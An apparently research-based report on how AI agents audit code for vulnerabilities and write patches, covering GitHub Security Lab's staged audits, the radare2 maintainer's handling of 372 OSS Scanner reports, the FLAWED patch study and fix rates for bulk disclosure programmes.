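| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35 of 49 (71%) | 13 of 40 |
| GPT-5.5 | 30 of 49 (61%) | 21 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18 of 49 (37%) | 7 of 40 |

The agents searching the repository started from a list of modified files, which probably made the search easier than an audit with little direction. Each figure comes from a single run, and GPT-5.5 judged whether each model's findings, including its own, matched the known flaw. Sonnet 4.6's lead over GPT-5.5 in the repository search could easily be due to chance.

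Scores on code changes may be lower partly because the agents were avoiding false alarms. The prompt for that task instructed them to miss a theoretical problem rather than report noise. In 12 of the 40 cases, Opus 4.7 opened no files and reported no problems.

Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri didn't measure precision, because their list contains only flaws that somebody had already reported. In one case, Sonnet 4.6 missed the known leak of private messages but reported eight findings about missing permission checks in the same service. Some or all of the eight may be real, so counting them as false alarms would repeat the mistake of treating an incomplete list as complete.

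Paina and colleagues show how large that mistake can be. At most 8% of the findings in any full audit matched a bug that the maintainers fixed within 18 months. But a panel of models checked a sample of the unmatched findings by trying to demonstrate each bug on the running code, and confirmed 84% of them. A person who graded 180 of the findings agreed with the panel in 93% of the cases where both reached a verdict. The share of valid findings ranged from 64% to 73% for Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Muse Spark 1.3, and from 89% to 95% for the other models in the sample.

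These rates are far above the 14% and 18% of 2025, partly because they are for bugs rather than vulnerabilities. A bug is real if the program does the wrong thing, but a vulnerability also requires an attacker who can reach it and gain something from it. The models were also given a description of each project and examined a few files at a time. When Paina and colleagues simply asked an agent to audit a whole repository, it found less than 1% of the known bugs.

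Results from Claude Code's built-in security review have changed a lot since 2025, but they still depend on its instructions. That year, Semgrep ran it on three whole applications and found one real flaw, but Anthropic had designed it for reviewing code changes. A year later, the same command with Opus 5 found 85 of the 108 flaws in Snyk's benchmark, many of them in demonstration programs or planted for the test. It did worst on three classes of flaw that its instructions tell it to ignore or to report only when almost certain. When Tal and colleagues replaced those instructions with a general audit prompt, the same model found 16 of the 20 flaws in these classes instead of nine.

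## Access-control flaws: GitHub Security Lab's staged audits

Access-control flaws, such as the missing ownership check on the tool library's loan page, involve no dangerous operation that a rule-based scanner could look for. The page's code would be correct if the library wanted all loans to be public, so an auditor has to infer from the rest of the application whether loans are meant to be private.

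*ABSENTIA* (Duarte, Oke et al., 2026) describes authorization as a relation between a user *u* and a resource *r*, written permitted(*u*, *r*), which each application defines for itself. Programmers can get it wrong by leaving out a check or checking the wrong thing, such as a user's role when ownership matters. A page can therefore be unsafe even if it has a check. It can also be safe without one if code elsewhere already limits users to their own records.

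Duarte and colleagues collected 30 published access-control flaws from 25 open-source web applications. Neither CodeQL nor Semgrep's scanner found any of them, although Semgrep's scanner reported 6,398 findings in the same code. Semgrep says an auditor has to establish four things: which value the user controls, which object that value identifies, which object the permission check covers, and which object the program finally reads or changes. A program has a flaw if it checks permission for one object and changes another.

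### The stages of an audit

GitHub Security Lab, a research team at the code-hosting company, built the Taskflow Agent to take a model through this kind of reasoning in steps. A taskflow is a file that lists prompts and the order in which to run them. GitHub prefers this to one long prompt because models have limited context and often skip steps in complex tasks. An audit has four stages:

1. The model divides the repository into components by function, because a website and a command-line tool in the same repository may need different security rules.
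2. For each component, it records where untrusted input can enter, which web addresses accept it, and what users can do in normal operation.
3. It proposes types of flaw that are likely in that component.
4. It examines each proposal in a fresh context, reads the code and decides whether the flaw exists.

In the tool library, the second stage might record that members can view their own loans. The third might propose that a member could read another member's loans, and the fourth would look for an ownership check on the loan page.

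A database carries the components, entry points, permitted actions and proposals from one stage to the next. The auditing model doesn't receive the conversation that led to a proposal, and its instructions describe the proposals as speculation. At first, the model sometimes began auditing its own ideas during the third stage, so the researchers told it not to.

### What people wrote in advance

A person starts an audit with one command that names the repository. The command runs a long set of instructions written by specialists, so the audit has more direction than it appears to. It takes an hour or two for a medium-sized project, and GitHub Security Lab warns that large ones can take several hours.

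Those instructions give separate guidance for libraries and applications. They tell the model to leave out low-severity issues and attacks that need an already compromised system. In the last stage, a finding counts as a vulnerability only if an attacker gains a privilege that the component isn't meant to give. The model must describe a realistic attack and cite files and line numbers. The prompt also includes the statement "it is ok to conclude that there is no security issue", whereas Semgrep's 2025 prompt told agents that the code contained flaws.

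Some of this guidance came from GitHub's earlier work using the agent to triage CodeQL's warnings. The researchers turned their usual reasons for dismissing a warning into a list of checks, and the agent helped them find about 30 real flaws. But the general audit prompts don't contain any project's permission rules, so the model still has to work those out.

### From 1,003 proposals to 19 reports

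GitHub published figures from audits of about 40 repositories using models from OpenAI's GPT-5 series. Most of the repositories were web applications with many users. The researchers tried to reproduce every distinct finding that the models kept.

| Step | Findings | Real | Serious enough to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's proposals | 1,003 | about 11% | about 3% |
| Kept after the audit stage | 139 | about 78% | about 21% |
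| Kept, without duplicates | 91 | 71 (78%) | 19 (21%) |
| Kept by the researchers | 19 | 19 | 19 |

The percentages in the first two rows are estimates that assume real and false findings were duplicated equally often. The duplicates arose because each repository went through the audit about twice. The first row also assumes that the model was right to reject the other 864 proposals. Nobody checked those, so the detection rate is unknown. GitHub had worried that such strict instructions would make the model reject real flaws, and considered the matter settled once the first audits found some, but that doesn't show how many others the model rejected.

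Precision is 78% counting every real flaw and 21% counting only serious ones. The first figure is far above the 14% and 18% of Semgrep's unstaged agents, though the models and standards differed. The researchers still had to check almost five findings for every one they reported. They found about one serious flaw for every two repositories, and GitHub says the ratio stayed roughly the same as it tested more repositories. By the time it published these figures, GitHub had reported more than 80 flaws, and about 20 of them were public.

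GitHub breaks down the model's decisions by class, but not the researchers' decisions.

| Class | Proposed | Kept by the model | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access control, including IDOR | 241 | 38 | 16% |
| Cross-site scripting | 131 | 17 | 13% |
| Cross-site request forgery | 110 | 17 | 15% |
| Authentication | 91 | 15 | 16% |
| Security misconfiguration | 75 | 13 | 17% |
| Path traversal | 61 | 10 | 16% |
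| Server-side request forgery | 45 | 7 | 16% |
| Command injection | 39 | 5 | 13% |
| Business logic | 24 | 6 | 25% |
| SQL injection | 9 | 0 | 0% |
| Memory safety | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| All others | 177 | 11 | 6% |

(In cross-site request forgery, a hostile website makes a visitor's browser send a request to another site where the visitor is logged in. The proposals in the table add up to 1,006, three more than GitHub's total.)

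GitHub concludes that models are particularly good at finding logic bugs. It cites the 25% rate for business logic and the fact that the model kept more access-control flaws than cross-site scripting and request forgery flaws combined. The 25% rate rests on six findings. The second difference is small, since the model kept 38 of the 241 access-control flaws it had proposed and 34 of the 241 flaws in the other two classes. These rates also measure how often the model kept its own proposals, not how often they were correct.

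Better evidence comes from GitHub Security Lab's *All advisories discovered with AI agents*, a list of flaws that people have checked. Of its 25 entries for 2026 on web applications and frameworks, 18 mainly concern access control, leaked credentials or faulty logins. The other seven are mostly cross-site scripting and SQL injection. This pattern is probably due in part to the lab's preference for applications with many users, where permissions matter most.

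The small number of memory-safety proposals is unsurprising, since most of the projects use languages that prevent such flaws. GitHub also suspected that its taskflows were poor at finding them. It has since added a fuzzing taskflow, which Morales (2026) presents in *AI-powered fuzzing with the GitHub Security Lab Taskflow Agent*.

### A weak permission check in Outline

On the first run, the agent found a permissions flaw in Outline, a web application in which teams write and share documents. Outline lets people with the "update" permission edit a document, but they need the stronger "manageUsers" permission to decide who else has access.

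According to GitHub Security Lab's advisory, the functions that add or remove a single user correctly required the "manageUsers" permission, but those that add or remove a group required only "update". An editor could therefore become an administrator of the document by adding a group they belonged to and giving it administrator rights. The fix is to require "manageUsers" for groups as well.

The agent's report named the two permissions, the relevant lines and the conditions for an attack. The researchers confirmed on a test installation that the flaw worked exactly as described. They reported it on 13 November 2025, and Outline's developers fixed it three days later. NVD's *CVE-2025-64487 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, gives 1.1.0 as the first safe version. The severity score is 7.6 out of 10, which OSV's *CVE-2025-64487* (2026) lists as high.

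The agent could work out most of this flaw from Outline's own code, because the functions for single users showed which permission the developers thought necessary. It also had to recognise that adding a group is another way of adding people. A second flaw in the same advisory has a similar cause. Outline blocked suspended users from making ordinary web requests, but not from using the separate connection that delivers live updates. An auditor could find both flaws by comparing two pieces of code that should apply the same rule.

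### How much understanding the flaws required

Finding the most dramatic flaw took little understanding of the application. In one configuration of the chat program Rocket.Chat, anyone could log in to an account with any password. The function that checks passwords returns a promise, a JavaScript object that stands for a result the program doesn't have yet. The login code tested the promise itself, which JavaScript always treats as true, instead of using the keyword `await` to wait for the result. GitHub Security Lab reported the flaw on 9 January 2026, and the first fixed version came out three days later.

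The agent had to follow the password check across several files and know how promises work. But it didn't have to infer any rule specific to Rocket.Chat, because every login page should reject a wrong password. The researchers set up the right configuration and wrote a proof of concept themselves.

Finding flaws in online shops required more knowledge of what the software is for. In WooCommerce, a logged-in customer could view the orders of guests, people who had bought something without an account. Spree, another shop program, checked who owned an address, but guests could bypass the check and see other guests' addresses and phone numbers. To recognise these flaws, an auditor has to know that a guest's details are private even though no account owns them. This is common knowledge, so the model didn't have to discover an unusual policy. The researchers also helped direct the search by adding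 more shops to their list after the WooCommerce finding, and they found similar flaws in Spree and two others.

Perhaps the best sign of understanding is a finding that the model rejected. In one document-sharing application, a user with read-only access to a document could make an editable copy of it, which looks like a missing permission check. The model reasoned that the user could already copy and paste the text into a new document, so the missing check gave them no new ability.

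Semgrep's *Can LLMs Detect IDORs?* (2025) sorted the findings of unstaged agents into four levels of difficulty, the easiest being code with no authorization at all. GitHub hasn't sorted its 19 serious flaws this way, so nobody outside the lab can tell how many were at the easiest level.

Repairing a flaw also tests models, because the new check has to match what the developers intended. *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* (2026) tested models on 46 real flaws from six applications. On average, models repaired 38% of the flaws in a single step, and 66% when they also got feedback and help finding the relevant code. Claude Code with Opus 4.8 repaired 79%. Working out each application's intended policy remained the main obstacle to reliable repairs.

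### Why the researchers rejected 72 findings

The researchers couldn't reproduce 20 of the 91 distinct findings. GitHub doesn't count any of these as hallucinations, because the code the model cited existed and the researchers could follow its argument. Often something outside the code prevented the attack, such as browser features that block some cross-site scripting. In other cases the model had overlooked one of an application's several layers of login checks. The model also devised a technically informed way to escape a sandbox for running scripts, but other protections would have stopped it.

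Another 52 findings were real but too minor to report. In some, an attacker could make the server send a request but learn only the status code of the reply. Others required a malicious administrator during installation. These minor findings made up 57% of the distinct findings that the model kept, even though the proposal prompt included an instruction to leave out low-severity issues. GitHub nevertheless writes that models are good at rejecting such issues.

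GitHub then added a stage to filter out minor flaws. It removed about half of them and a couple of borderline flaws that the researchers had reported. If it had removed 26 minor flaws and two reported ones from the 91 findings and nothing else, 63 would have remained, and the share worth reporting would have risen only from 21% to 27%.

A later project had the same trouble. In *How we found 24 Android vulnerabilities*, Stubbings (2026) used taskflows written specifically for mobile apps. *GitHub's AI agent found 24 Android app vulnerabilities* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model kept flagging minor issues after Stubbings had told it not to. It also overestimated some attacks, including one where an attacker could change a file in shared storage but the app silently used a protected copy instead.

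Threat modelling was hardest for desktop applications, where it is often unclear whether a program should trust other programs on the same computer. Reading the code more carefully may not settle that question, because developers can reasonably disagree about it.

### What the stages contribute

GitHub hasn't published a comparison with the same model working without stages. Duarte and colleagues ran such a comparison with their own system, ABSENTIA. ABSENTIA first lists an application's routes (each a web address plus the type of request it accepts), then gives each route to a separate agent. The agent writes down what the route should guarantee, such as that only the owner can see an invoice, and tries to describe a request that would break the guarantee. All the setups in the table used the open model MiniMax M2.5.

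| Setup | Known flaws found | Reports per audit | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent for the whole repository | 3 of 30 | 6 | 74% |
| One agent per route | 18 of 30 | 119 | 41% |
| One agent per route, with stated guarantees | 19 of 30 | 77 | 51% |

Most of the improvement in detection rate came from dividing the work by route, which forced the model to read more. The applications had a median of 220 routes. The single agent used an average of only 59 of its 200 allowed steps, and in 24 of 30 runs it treated the audit as finished and stopped. It was also the most precise of the three, so staging detected more flaws but raised more false alarms. The median cost of a staged audit was $44.

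Stating the guarantees removed a third of the reports without losing known flaws, but it is doubtful that it also made the reports more accurate. The precision figures in the table are based on the verdicts of another model, Claude Opus 4.8. A security researcher who checked a sample without seeing those verdicts confirmed 42% of the reports made with stated guarantees and 43% of those made without them.

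The staged audits still required judgement. For eight of the 11 flaws that ABSENTIA missed, an agent had received the right route but failed to report the problem. Claude Sonnet 5, a stronger model, found 22 of the 27 flaws whose routes were on the list, compared with 19 for MiniMax. Duarte and colleagues didn't test Sonnet 5 without stages, so a stronger model may depend less on staging than the table suggests. According to Zorz (2026), in *Too many instructions can hold back AI security audits*, GitHub's researchers have become wary of over-directing the model, but one of them still checks every report.

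## radare2: 372 reports to one maintainer

GitHub's researchers checked their agent's findings before any developer saw them. In autumn 2026, Anthropic's OSS Scanner sent 372 vulnerability reports to the maintainer of radare2 without this check, according to the maintainer's account in *Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026).

radare2 is a free set of tools for examining compiled programs whose source code isn't available. People use it to study malware, among other things, so it often opens files that somebody made with bad intentions. If radare2 mishandles such a file, the file may be able to attack the person studying it.

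The project has over a million lines of code, and one person, pancake, maintains it as a hobby. It is not neglected, though. For years pancake had run static analysis and fuzzing on it, with tools that detect memory errors. Early in 2026 pancake also got access to Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for finding and fixing flaws with AI, and fixed all the bugs it found. The 372 reports therefore describe what was left after these earlier checks and fixes.

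### What the scanner did

OSS Scanner is a free service that searches for vulnerabilities in open-source projects whose maintainers ask for it. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic's earlier scans had found over 29,000 possible flaws by October 2026, and that the company had reviewed only about 6,000 of them by hand. Projects that enrol get their reports sooner because nobody at Anthropic reviews them first.

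Enrolling took pancake very little work. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, filled in and submitted the application, and the reports arrived by email two weeks later, at one in the morning.

The scanner first builds radare2 with AddressSanitizer, which stops the program and writes a detailed log when it detects an illegal memory access. The model then looks for flaws and tests each one by writing and running a proof of concept. For memory-safety flaws, the crash log is almost as clear a signal as a profit on a copied blockchain. Access-control flaws cause no crash, so they need another kind of proof.

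Maintainers can also tell the scanner what to test, which inputs to distrust and how to rate severity (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers*). Pancake wrote the radare2 prompt with GPT-6.1, and it may have led the scanner to some of the more obscure flaws. But pancake gives much of the credit to Anthropic's private software around the model. The search was more guided than a low-direction audit, even though the maintainer did little to start it.

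### What the reports contained

Each report came in its own folder. The main file gave a severity rating, the type of weakness, its location by file, function and line, and the exact version of the code. The reports also included steps to reproduce the flaw, crash logs and proposed patches.

One published example is a flaw in rapatch2, radare2's tool for applying patches to files. The tool's sandbox option should limit what a patch file can do, but a patch file could still run radare2 and shell commands. Someone who turned on the sandbox before applying a stranger's patch could end up running the stranger's commands. The fix is to apply the sandbox's limits to everything a patch file can trigger.

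The batch also included command injection, path traversal, information leaks, authentication bypasses and misplaced trust in data from the network. Several other classes of bug are more typical of C programs that read complicated files.

| Class | Cause | Usual fix |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-bounds read or write | The program goes past the end of a block of memory, often because it trusts a length given in a file | Compare the length with the size of the block first |
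| Format string flaw | Input serves as the template that tells a printing function what to print | Use a fixed template and pass the input as a value |
| Escape sequence injection | Text printed to a terminal contains control codes that the terminal obeys | Remove or encode the control codes |
| Allocation bomb | A small input makes the program request a huge amount of memory | Set a limit before requesting the memory |

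The account doesn't break down the reports by class or severity. Its subtitle calls all 372 vulnerabilities critical, but the scanner rated the rapatch2 flaw only high.

### No false positives

All 372 reports could be tested, and pancake found no false positives among them. This is one maintainer's judgement, and nobody else has published a check of the batch. It agrees with a test that Anthropic arranged before the launch. Penetration testers, who look for security flaws professionally, assessed 97 high- or critical-severity findings from an early version of the scanner, covering 48 projects. Eighty-five met Anthropic's criteria for disclosure, 11 were real but duplicated known issues or other findings, and one was invalid.

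The difference between one invalid finding in 97 and none in 372 could easily be due to chance. If the two groups were equally reliable and one of the 469 findings was invalid, that finding would be in the smaller group about one time in five.

The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet, were less satisfied with the same scanner. They received 45 reports on 5 November, and *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) describes how they assessed each one.

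| Findings | Judged by | Real problems | Accepted as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97 in 48 projects, high or critical | Penetration testers | 96 (99%) | 85 (88%), excluding duplicates |
| 372 in radare2 | Its maintainer | 372 (100%) | not reported separately |
| 45 in curl, nearly all low | Its maintainers | 41 (91%) | 5 (11%) |

Thirty-six of the curl reports described ordinary bugs with no real security consequences. Three didn't describe bugs, and one proposed replacing correct code with a change that would have introduced the vulnerability the report warned about.

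Much of the gap in the last column comes from the standards people applied. The launch check left out everything below high severity, while the scanner had rated 44 of its 45 curl findings as low. The curl project had also recently become stricter about calling minor problems vulnerabilities. Under curl's rules, pancake would probably have classified some of the radare2 reports as ordinary bugs.

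### Two hundred fixes in four days

radare2's security policy is to fix and publicly disclose every known vulnerability within 24 hours. That is reasonable for a hobby project that gets a report now and then, and hopeless for 372 at once. At the one to eight hours per report that Aniszczyk and colleagues estimate, merely reviewing the batch would take between nine weeks and almost a year and a half of full-time work.

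So pancake asked NowSecure, where pancake works, for a couple of weeks to work on the reports, and fixed about 200 in the first four days. Even with twelve-hour days, that is less than 15 minutes per report, though some fixes may have closed several reports at once. Three coding agents helped, running Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Astra and a DeepSeek Flash model, but pancake still did a lot of reviewing and testing by hand. A volunteer whose employer had no interest in the project would have had to do all this in the evenings.

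Keeping track of the reports took part of the effort. An agent turned their headers into tables and to-do lists, and a script counted how many findings were fixed and how many remained. The cheaper, faster model answered quick questions about what a report meant, because a bug's description can be harder to understand than the bug itself. Stenberg similarly complains that the curl reports were long even when the problem was simple.

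### From 372 reports to 1,500 findings

The list grew as pancake worked through it. For each report, an agent investigated the flaw, fixed it and reviewed the fix. It then extracted the pattern of the bug from the patch and the proof of concept, and searched a particular area of the code for similar lines. One report could lead to four more bugs.

The 372 reports eventually became roughly 1,500 findings, and pancake says he or she personally checked every new one. The total includes duplicates and problems that would need a broader redesign, so the number of separate flaws is lower. Nobody has published the share of duplicates for radare2, but Momeu and Sen's repeated audits showed that it can be large.

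Still, the growth suggests the scanner's first pass was far from complete, even in the places it had examined. It also means that the maintainer's work can extend beyond the reported bugs even when every report is correct, because a correct report about one careless length check is a good reason to look at all the others.

Each vulnerability that deserves a public advisory takes more work than fixing the code. Someone also has to assess its impact, find the change that introduced it, check that the fix covers related cases and write all of this up. There were so many advisories that pancake wrote a new program, gsadv, to manage them and request CVE records.

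### Why the proposed patches needed rework

Anthropic sent proposed patches with the reports. Although the bugs were real, pancake found that the patches often needed reworking. Some fixed the symptom but not the cause, some ignored a design decision that mattered to the fix, and some left similar bugs in nearby code.

Suppose a file's entry count is given as 5,000 when it has only ten entries, and radare2 crashes while printing entry 11. A patch could add a check to the printing function. This would stop the proof of concept from working, but the functions that sort and search the entries would still use the false number. A better patch would reject the number when radare2 first reads the file, if the design allows it. A tool for studying malware may need to open damaged files that an ordinary program could refuse.

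The curl maintainers had a similar experience. A few of the patches they received were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to work through the report and write the fix. Eleven of the reported bugs were still open two weeks after the email. Neither project counted how many patches it could use unchanged.

### The FLAWED study

*Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (the acronym refers to patches that look like fixes but contain defects), published in August 2026, is the best-known attempt to measure the quality of AI-written patches, and among the most disputed. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet of the password-manager company 1Password had two models repair six serious vulnerabilities in open-source software, including the Linux kernel, the Chrome browser and the mail server Exim. Each complete fix involved several files, functions or code paths. Hoodlet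 told Bressers (2026), in *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet*, that the team chose flaws less than two months old so that the models couldn't have memorised the solutions.

The two models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, each worked under three conditions: writing a patch in one go, revising it with feedback from a validator, or exploring freely. The researchers tested each model in each condition with nine prompts per vulnerability, some of which contained wrong information, and repeated every combination 20 times. This produced 6,480 patches, of which they removed 400 because the model seemed to have looked up the official fix.

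1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) gives the overall results, and TechRadar's *Shock horror — AI-generated security patches fall short* breaks down the failures.

| Outcome | Share of 6,080 patches |
|---|---|
| Fixed the vulnerability and changed nothing else of importance | 26.0% |
| Fixed it but wrongly changed how the program behaves | 20.1% |
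| Left at least one way to exploit it | 49.3% |
| Fixed it but added a new vulnerability | 2.3% |
| Left it open and added a new one | 2.2% |

The share of clean fixes rose to 31% when the prompt contained only correct information about the flaw and its repair, and fell to 15% when the prompt was wrong about the cause or the kind of fix needed. The 31% figure is more relevant to radare2, where the reports identified the bugs correctly.

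More than a third of the patches in the first two rows were also fragile, because they blocked the route to a dangerous operation but left the operation in place. One of the six flaws was in Spring AI, a toolkit for building AI applications in Java. It passed user input to a component that can run code. The models often escaped certain characters in the input, whereas a sound fix replaces the component with a restricted version that can't run code.

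### Objections to the study

The security company Trail of Bits objected in a review that some prompts told the models to apply the wrong fix or forbade them to run tests, and that the models used only their default reasoning settings. The review, which Wheeler summarises for OpenSSF in *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, found that 2,634 of 3,067 patches (86%) blocked the exploit the researchers had supplied. Hussain (2026), in *FLAWED’s Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research*, also criticises the paper for arithmetic errors and for overlooking earlier research. She notes that Trail of Bits is a partner in OpenAI's own patching project and the former employer of all three 1Password researchers, so neither side is a complete outsider.

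The 86% and the 26% are compatible because they measure different things. A patch can block the one attack it was tested against and still leave another route to the same flaw, or break something that users need. These faults are similar to those pancake found in the radare2 patches. A team that accepts a patch as soon as the proof of concept stops working would miss them, and Pogorelec (2026) reports in *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* that benchmark scores often miss them too.

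The objections about the prompts are fair, but they can't explain all the failures, since most patches failed even with correct guidance. A bigger problem is that the 6,080 patches are repeated attempts at only six vulnerabilities, all chosen for being hard to fix, and the results varied greatly between them. The figures are therefore a poor estimate for vulnerabilities in general. Opus 4.8 did far better on access-control flaws when working in Claude Code. CyberScoop adds that 1Password didn't test stronger models such as Claude Mythos, which pancake credits with the radare2 findings. Many flaws in radare2 may need only a small change in one place, such as adding a missing length check, which is easier than redesigning Chrome's file access.

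Mierczuk and colleagues also argue that checking such a patch properly takes as much understanding as writing one, so a team gains little from having the model write it. That may be true for someone new to the code. But pancake already understood radare2 after years of work on it, and a wrong patch that points to the right line can still save such a person time. The pace of the first four days suggests that the patches did save time, although nobody has measured how many of those 200 fixes were complete.

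### Which projects can enrol

radare2 got these reports because it is well known and its maintainer asked for them. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner*, the service's information page, bases its criteria on those of OSS-Fuzz, an older service that fuzzes open-source projects. It accepts established projects that matter to infrastructure and to users' security, and considers how exposed a project is to remote attacks and how many people and other projects depend on it. Anthropic also looks at a project's age, how often it is updated, its licence and its popularity. New projects don't usually qualify, and neither do most copies that have split off from another project.

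A core maintainer has to apply for the service, which Anthropic intends for teams that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. That condition makes sense for reports that no human has reviewed, because a volunteer who can't answer five correct reports won't be helped by 300 more, some of them about trivial bugs. Enrolled projects can pause the reports. An unreviewed finding has no fixed disclosure deadline, though a 90-day period may begin if Anthropic later validates it.

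Anthropic evidently doesn't apply the condition strictly, since it accepted a project with one hobbyist and a 24-hour policy. But the criteria together exclude most of the poorly maintained code that agents could easily search. A WordPress plugin with 600 installations and no release for two years has too few users and updates, and quite possibly nobody left to apply. The same is true of the tool library's website. Anthropic also sends human-reviewed reports to projects that haven't enrolled, but its scans have concentrated on widely used software. A report on an abandoned plugin is more likely to come from someone who happened to pick it as a target, as in Sucuri's guest post, and may go to an address nobody reads.

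## Bulk disclosure: how many reports are valid and how many get fixed

OSS Scanner, which sent the radare2 reports, is part of a much larger effort in which Anthropic's models have been searching widely used open-source software for vulnerabilities since late 2025. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public count of what happened to the findings. The table gives the figures for 2 November 2026.

| Stage | Findings |
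|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after a firm's review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without that review | 3,225 |
| Answered by a maintainer | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability a model produces, before anyone checks it. Six security firms review the candidates, prioritizing critical and high-severity ones. They try to reproduce each finding, decide whether it is real and how serious it is, and write a report for the maintainer. By November they had reviewed about one candidate in six and confirmed 94.2% of those.

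Anthropic also sends some findings straight to maintainers, sometimes at their request. Together the two routes produced 5,087 reports to 680 projects. Maintainers had answered 71% of the reports and released fixes for 12%.

Human review is the slowest step before a report goes out. The firms had passed fewer than a third of the 6,009 confirmed findings to maintainers. The other 4,147 include both duplicates and real bugs that nobody has had time to report.

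### What "confirmed" includes

That 94.2% includes bugs that someone else had already reported and bugs that a maintainer is unlikely to fix, for instance because they are outside the project's threat model or in code that rarely runs. Anthropic itself considers the number of patches a more reliable measure of impact, though a slow one.

The same rate may not hold for the 31,590 candidates that no firm has reviewed. If it did, they would contain almost 30,000 more real bugs, but the firms didn't pick candidates at random, and some candidates are only hypotheses. In GitHub's staged audits, the model rejected 86% of its own proposals on closer review. Low-severity findings can still be correct, and most of OSS Scanner's low-severity reports to curl described real problems.

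Claude and the firms gave the same severity rating to 88% of the 1,868 findings that both had rated. They agreed least about the most serious ones. The firms accepted 170 of Claude's 302 critical ratings and lowered most of the others to high. Maintainers were more sceptical. Among findings that both Claude and a maintainer had assessed, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way, according to *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026).

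Garrity, of the vulnerability-tracking company VulnCheck, also compared the totals on Anthropic's dashboard with its disclosure ledger after an update in late August. The ledger lists findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. Each entry has a digital fingerprint of the finding's details, so outsiders can later check that Anthropic hasn't changed them. The dashboard showed 421 patched findings, but the ledger showed only 202. Anthropic doesn't explain the difference in its list of changes to the site.

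The ledger also had 245 withdrawn findings and two duplicates, together more than the number of fixed findings. Garrity therefore doubted Anthropic's figure at the time of 91.4% valid findings, but this is a weak reason for doubt because Anthropic also marks an entry as withdrawn when the bug was already known or when an edit to the details produces a new entry. Even if all 247 were false alarms, they would be only 9% of the ledger's 2,736 entries. The number of fixes also depends on how fast maintainers work, not just on whether the reports are right.

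Duplicates are a better-documented problem. In November, Anthropic lowered three of its totals after discovering that many of its reported findings duplicated each other. Garrity also found 18 bugs that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

### How many reports lead to a fix

Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, compiled fix rates for programmes that report vulnerabilities to software projects, with and without AI.

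| Programme | Reports | Fixed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Built into the project's own work** | | | |
| OSS-Fuzz, within 90 days | 23,907 | 16,952 | 71% |
| **Selected reports** | | | |
| Big Sleep | 87 | 82 | 94% |
| Project Zero, 2019 to 2021 | 376 | 351 | 93% |
| FuzzingBrain | 62 | 36 | 58% |
| **Bulk reports** | | | |
| syzbot, within 90 days | 8,387 | 2,168 | 26% |
| Anthropic, reviewed by a firm | 1,871 | 464 | 25% |
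| Patch the Planet | 2,118 | 506 | 24% |
| XBOW on HackerOne | 1,060 | 130 | 12% |
| Anthropic, sent directly | 3,216 | 165 | 5% |

Project Zero is a team of security researchers at Google, and Big Sleep is Google's AI agent for finding vulnerabilities. Syzbot fuzzes the Linux kernel and reports crashes to the kernel's developers. Trail of Bits runs Patch the Planet. The figures for Anthropic's two routes differ by nine reports from those on the dashboard, but the totals are the same.

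A low fix rate can still mean many fixes. Anthropic's 5,087 reports led to 629 fixes in about a year, while Project Zero's reports from three years led to 351. The unfixed reports matter because each describes a possible way to attack the software that someone else may also find.

### Why most bulk reports remain unfixed

Maintainers might leave a report unfixed because it is wrong, the bug is minor, they haven't had enough time yet, or they have too much else to do. Lbath and colleagues warn that the programmes differ in all these respects and in the software they target, so the table can't show which cause matters most. But the figures rule out some simple explanations.

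Wrong reports can't account for most of the unfixed ones, because maintainers had fixed only a quarter of the findings that the firms had confirmed and passed on. XBOW, which sells an agent that tests software for vulnerabilities, had a similar gap between valid reports and fixes. Its staff reviewed 1,060 reports before sending them through HackerOne, a platform where organisations receive vulnerability reports, often in return for a reward. By June 2025, the organisations had closed 886 of them and judged 72% of those (roughly 640) genuine, but only 130 had led to a fix.

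False alarms also don't explain why 25% of Anthropic's reports that a firm had reviewed were fixed, compared with 5% of those sent directly. If valid reports were equally likely to be fixed by either route, the direct reports would have to be about a fifth as likely to be valid as the reviewed ones, and about 80% of them would be false. The maintainers of curl and radare2 found a far smaller share of false reports among the unreviewed ones they received from OSS Scanner.

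The age of the reports explains more. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded that by 22 May Anthropic had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities and knew of 97 fixes, or 6%. By November the share known to be fixed had doubled, although more than two thirds of the reports were under six months old. Many of the direct reports may be much newer, since OSS Scanner started only in October. Radare2's maintainer alone fixed about 200 reports in four days. The table lists only 165 fixes for all direct reports, so that figure was either already out of date or missed this work.

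But more time won't get every report fixed. Even if all 629 fixes went to the 1,596 reports sent by 22 May, about 60% of those reports were still unfixed more than five months later. Anthropic has since removed duplicates from its totals, so the true minimum share may be somewhat lower. Five months is a long wait in this field. The Zero Day Initiative passes researchers' findings to software vendors, and in a sample of its cases that ended in a fix, the median wait was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026.

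Severity is harder to separate from the route a report takes, because the firms deal with critical and high-severity findings first. If maintainers fixed those and left the minor ones for later, there would be a gap like the one between 25% and 5% even if the reports were equally accurate. Researchers could use the dashboard's severity filter to compare reports of equal severity and age, but Lbath and colleagues' table doesn't make that comparison.

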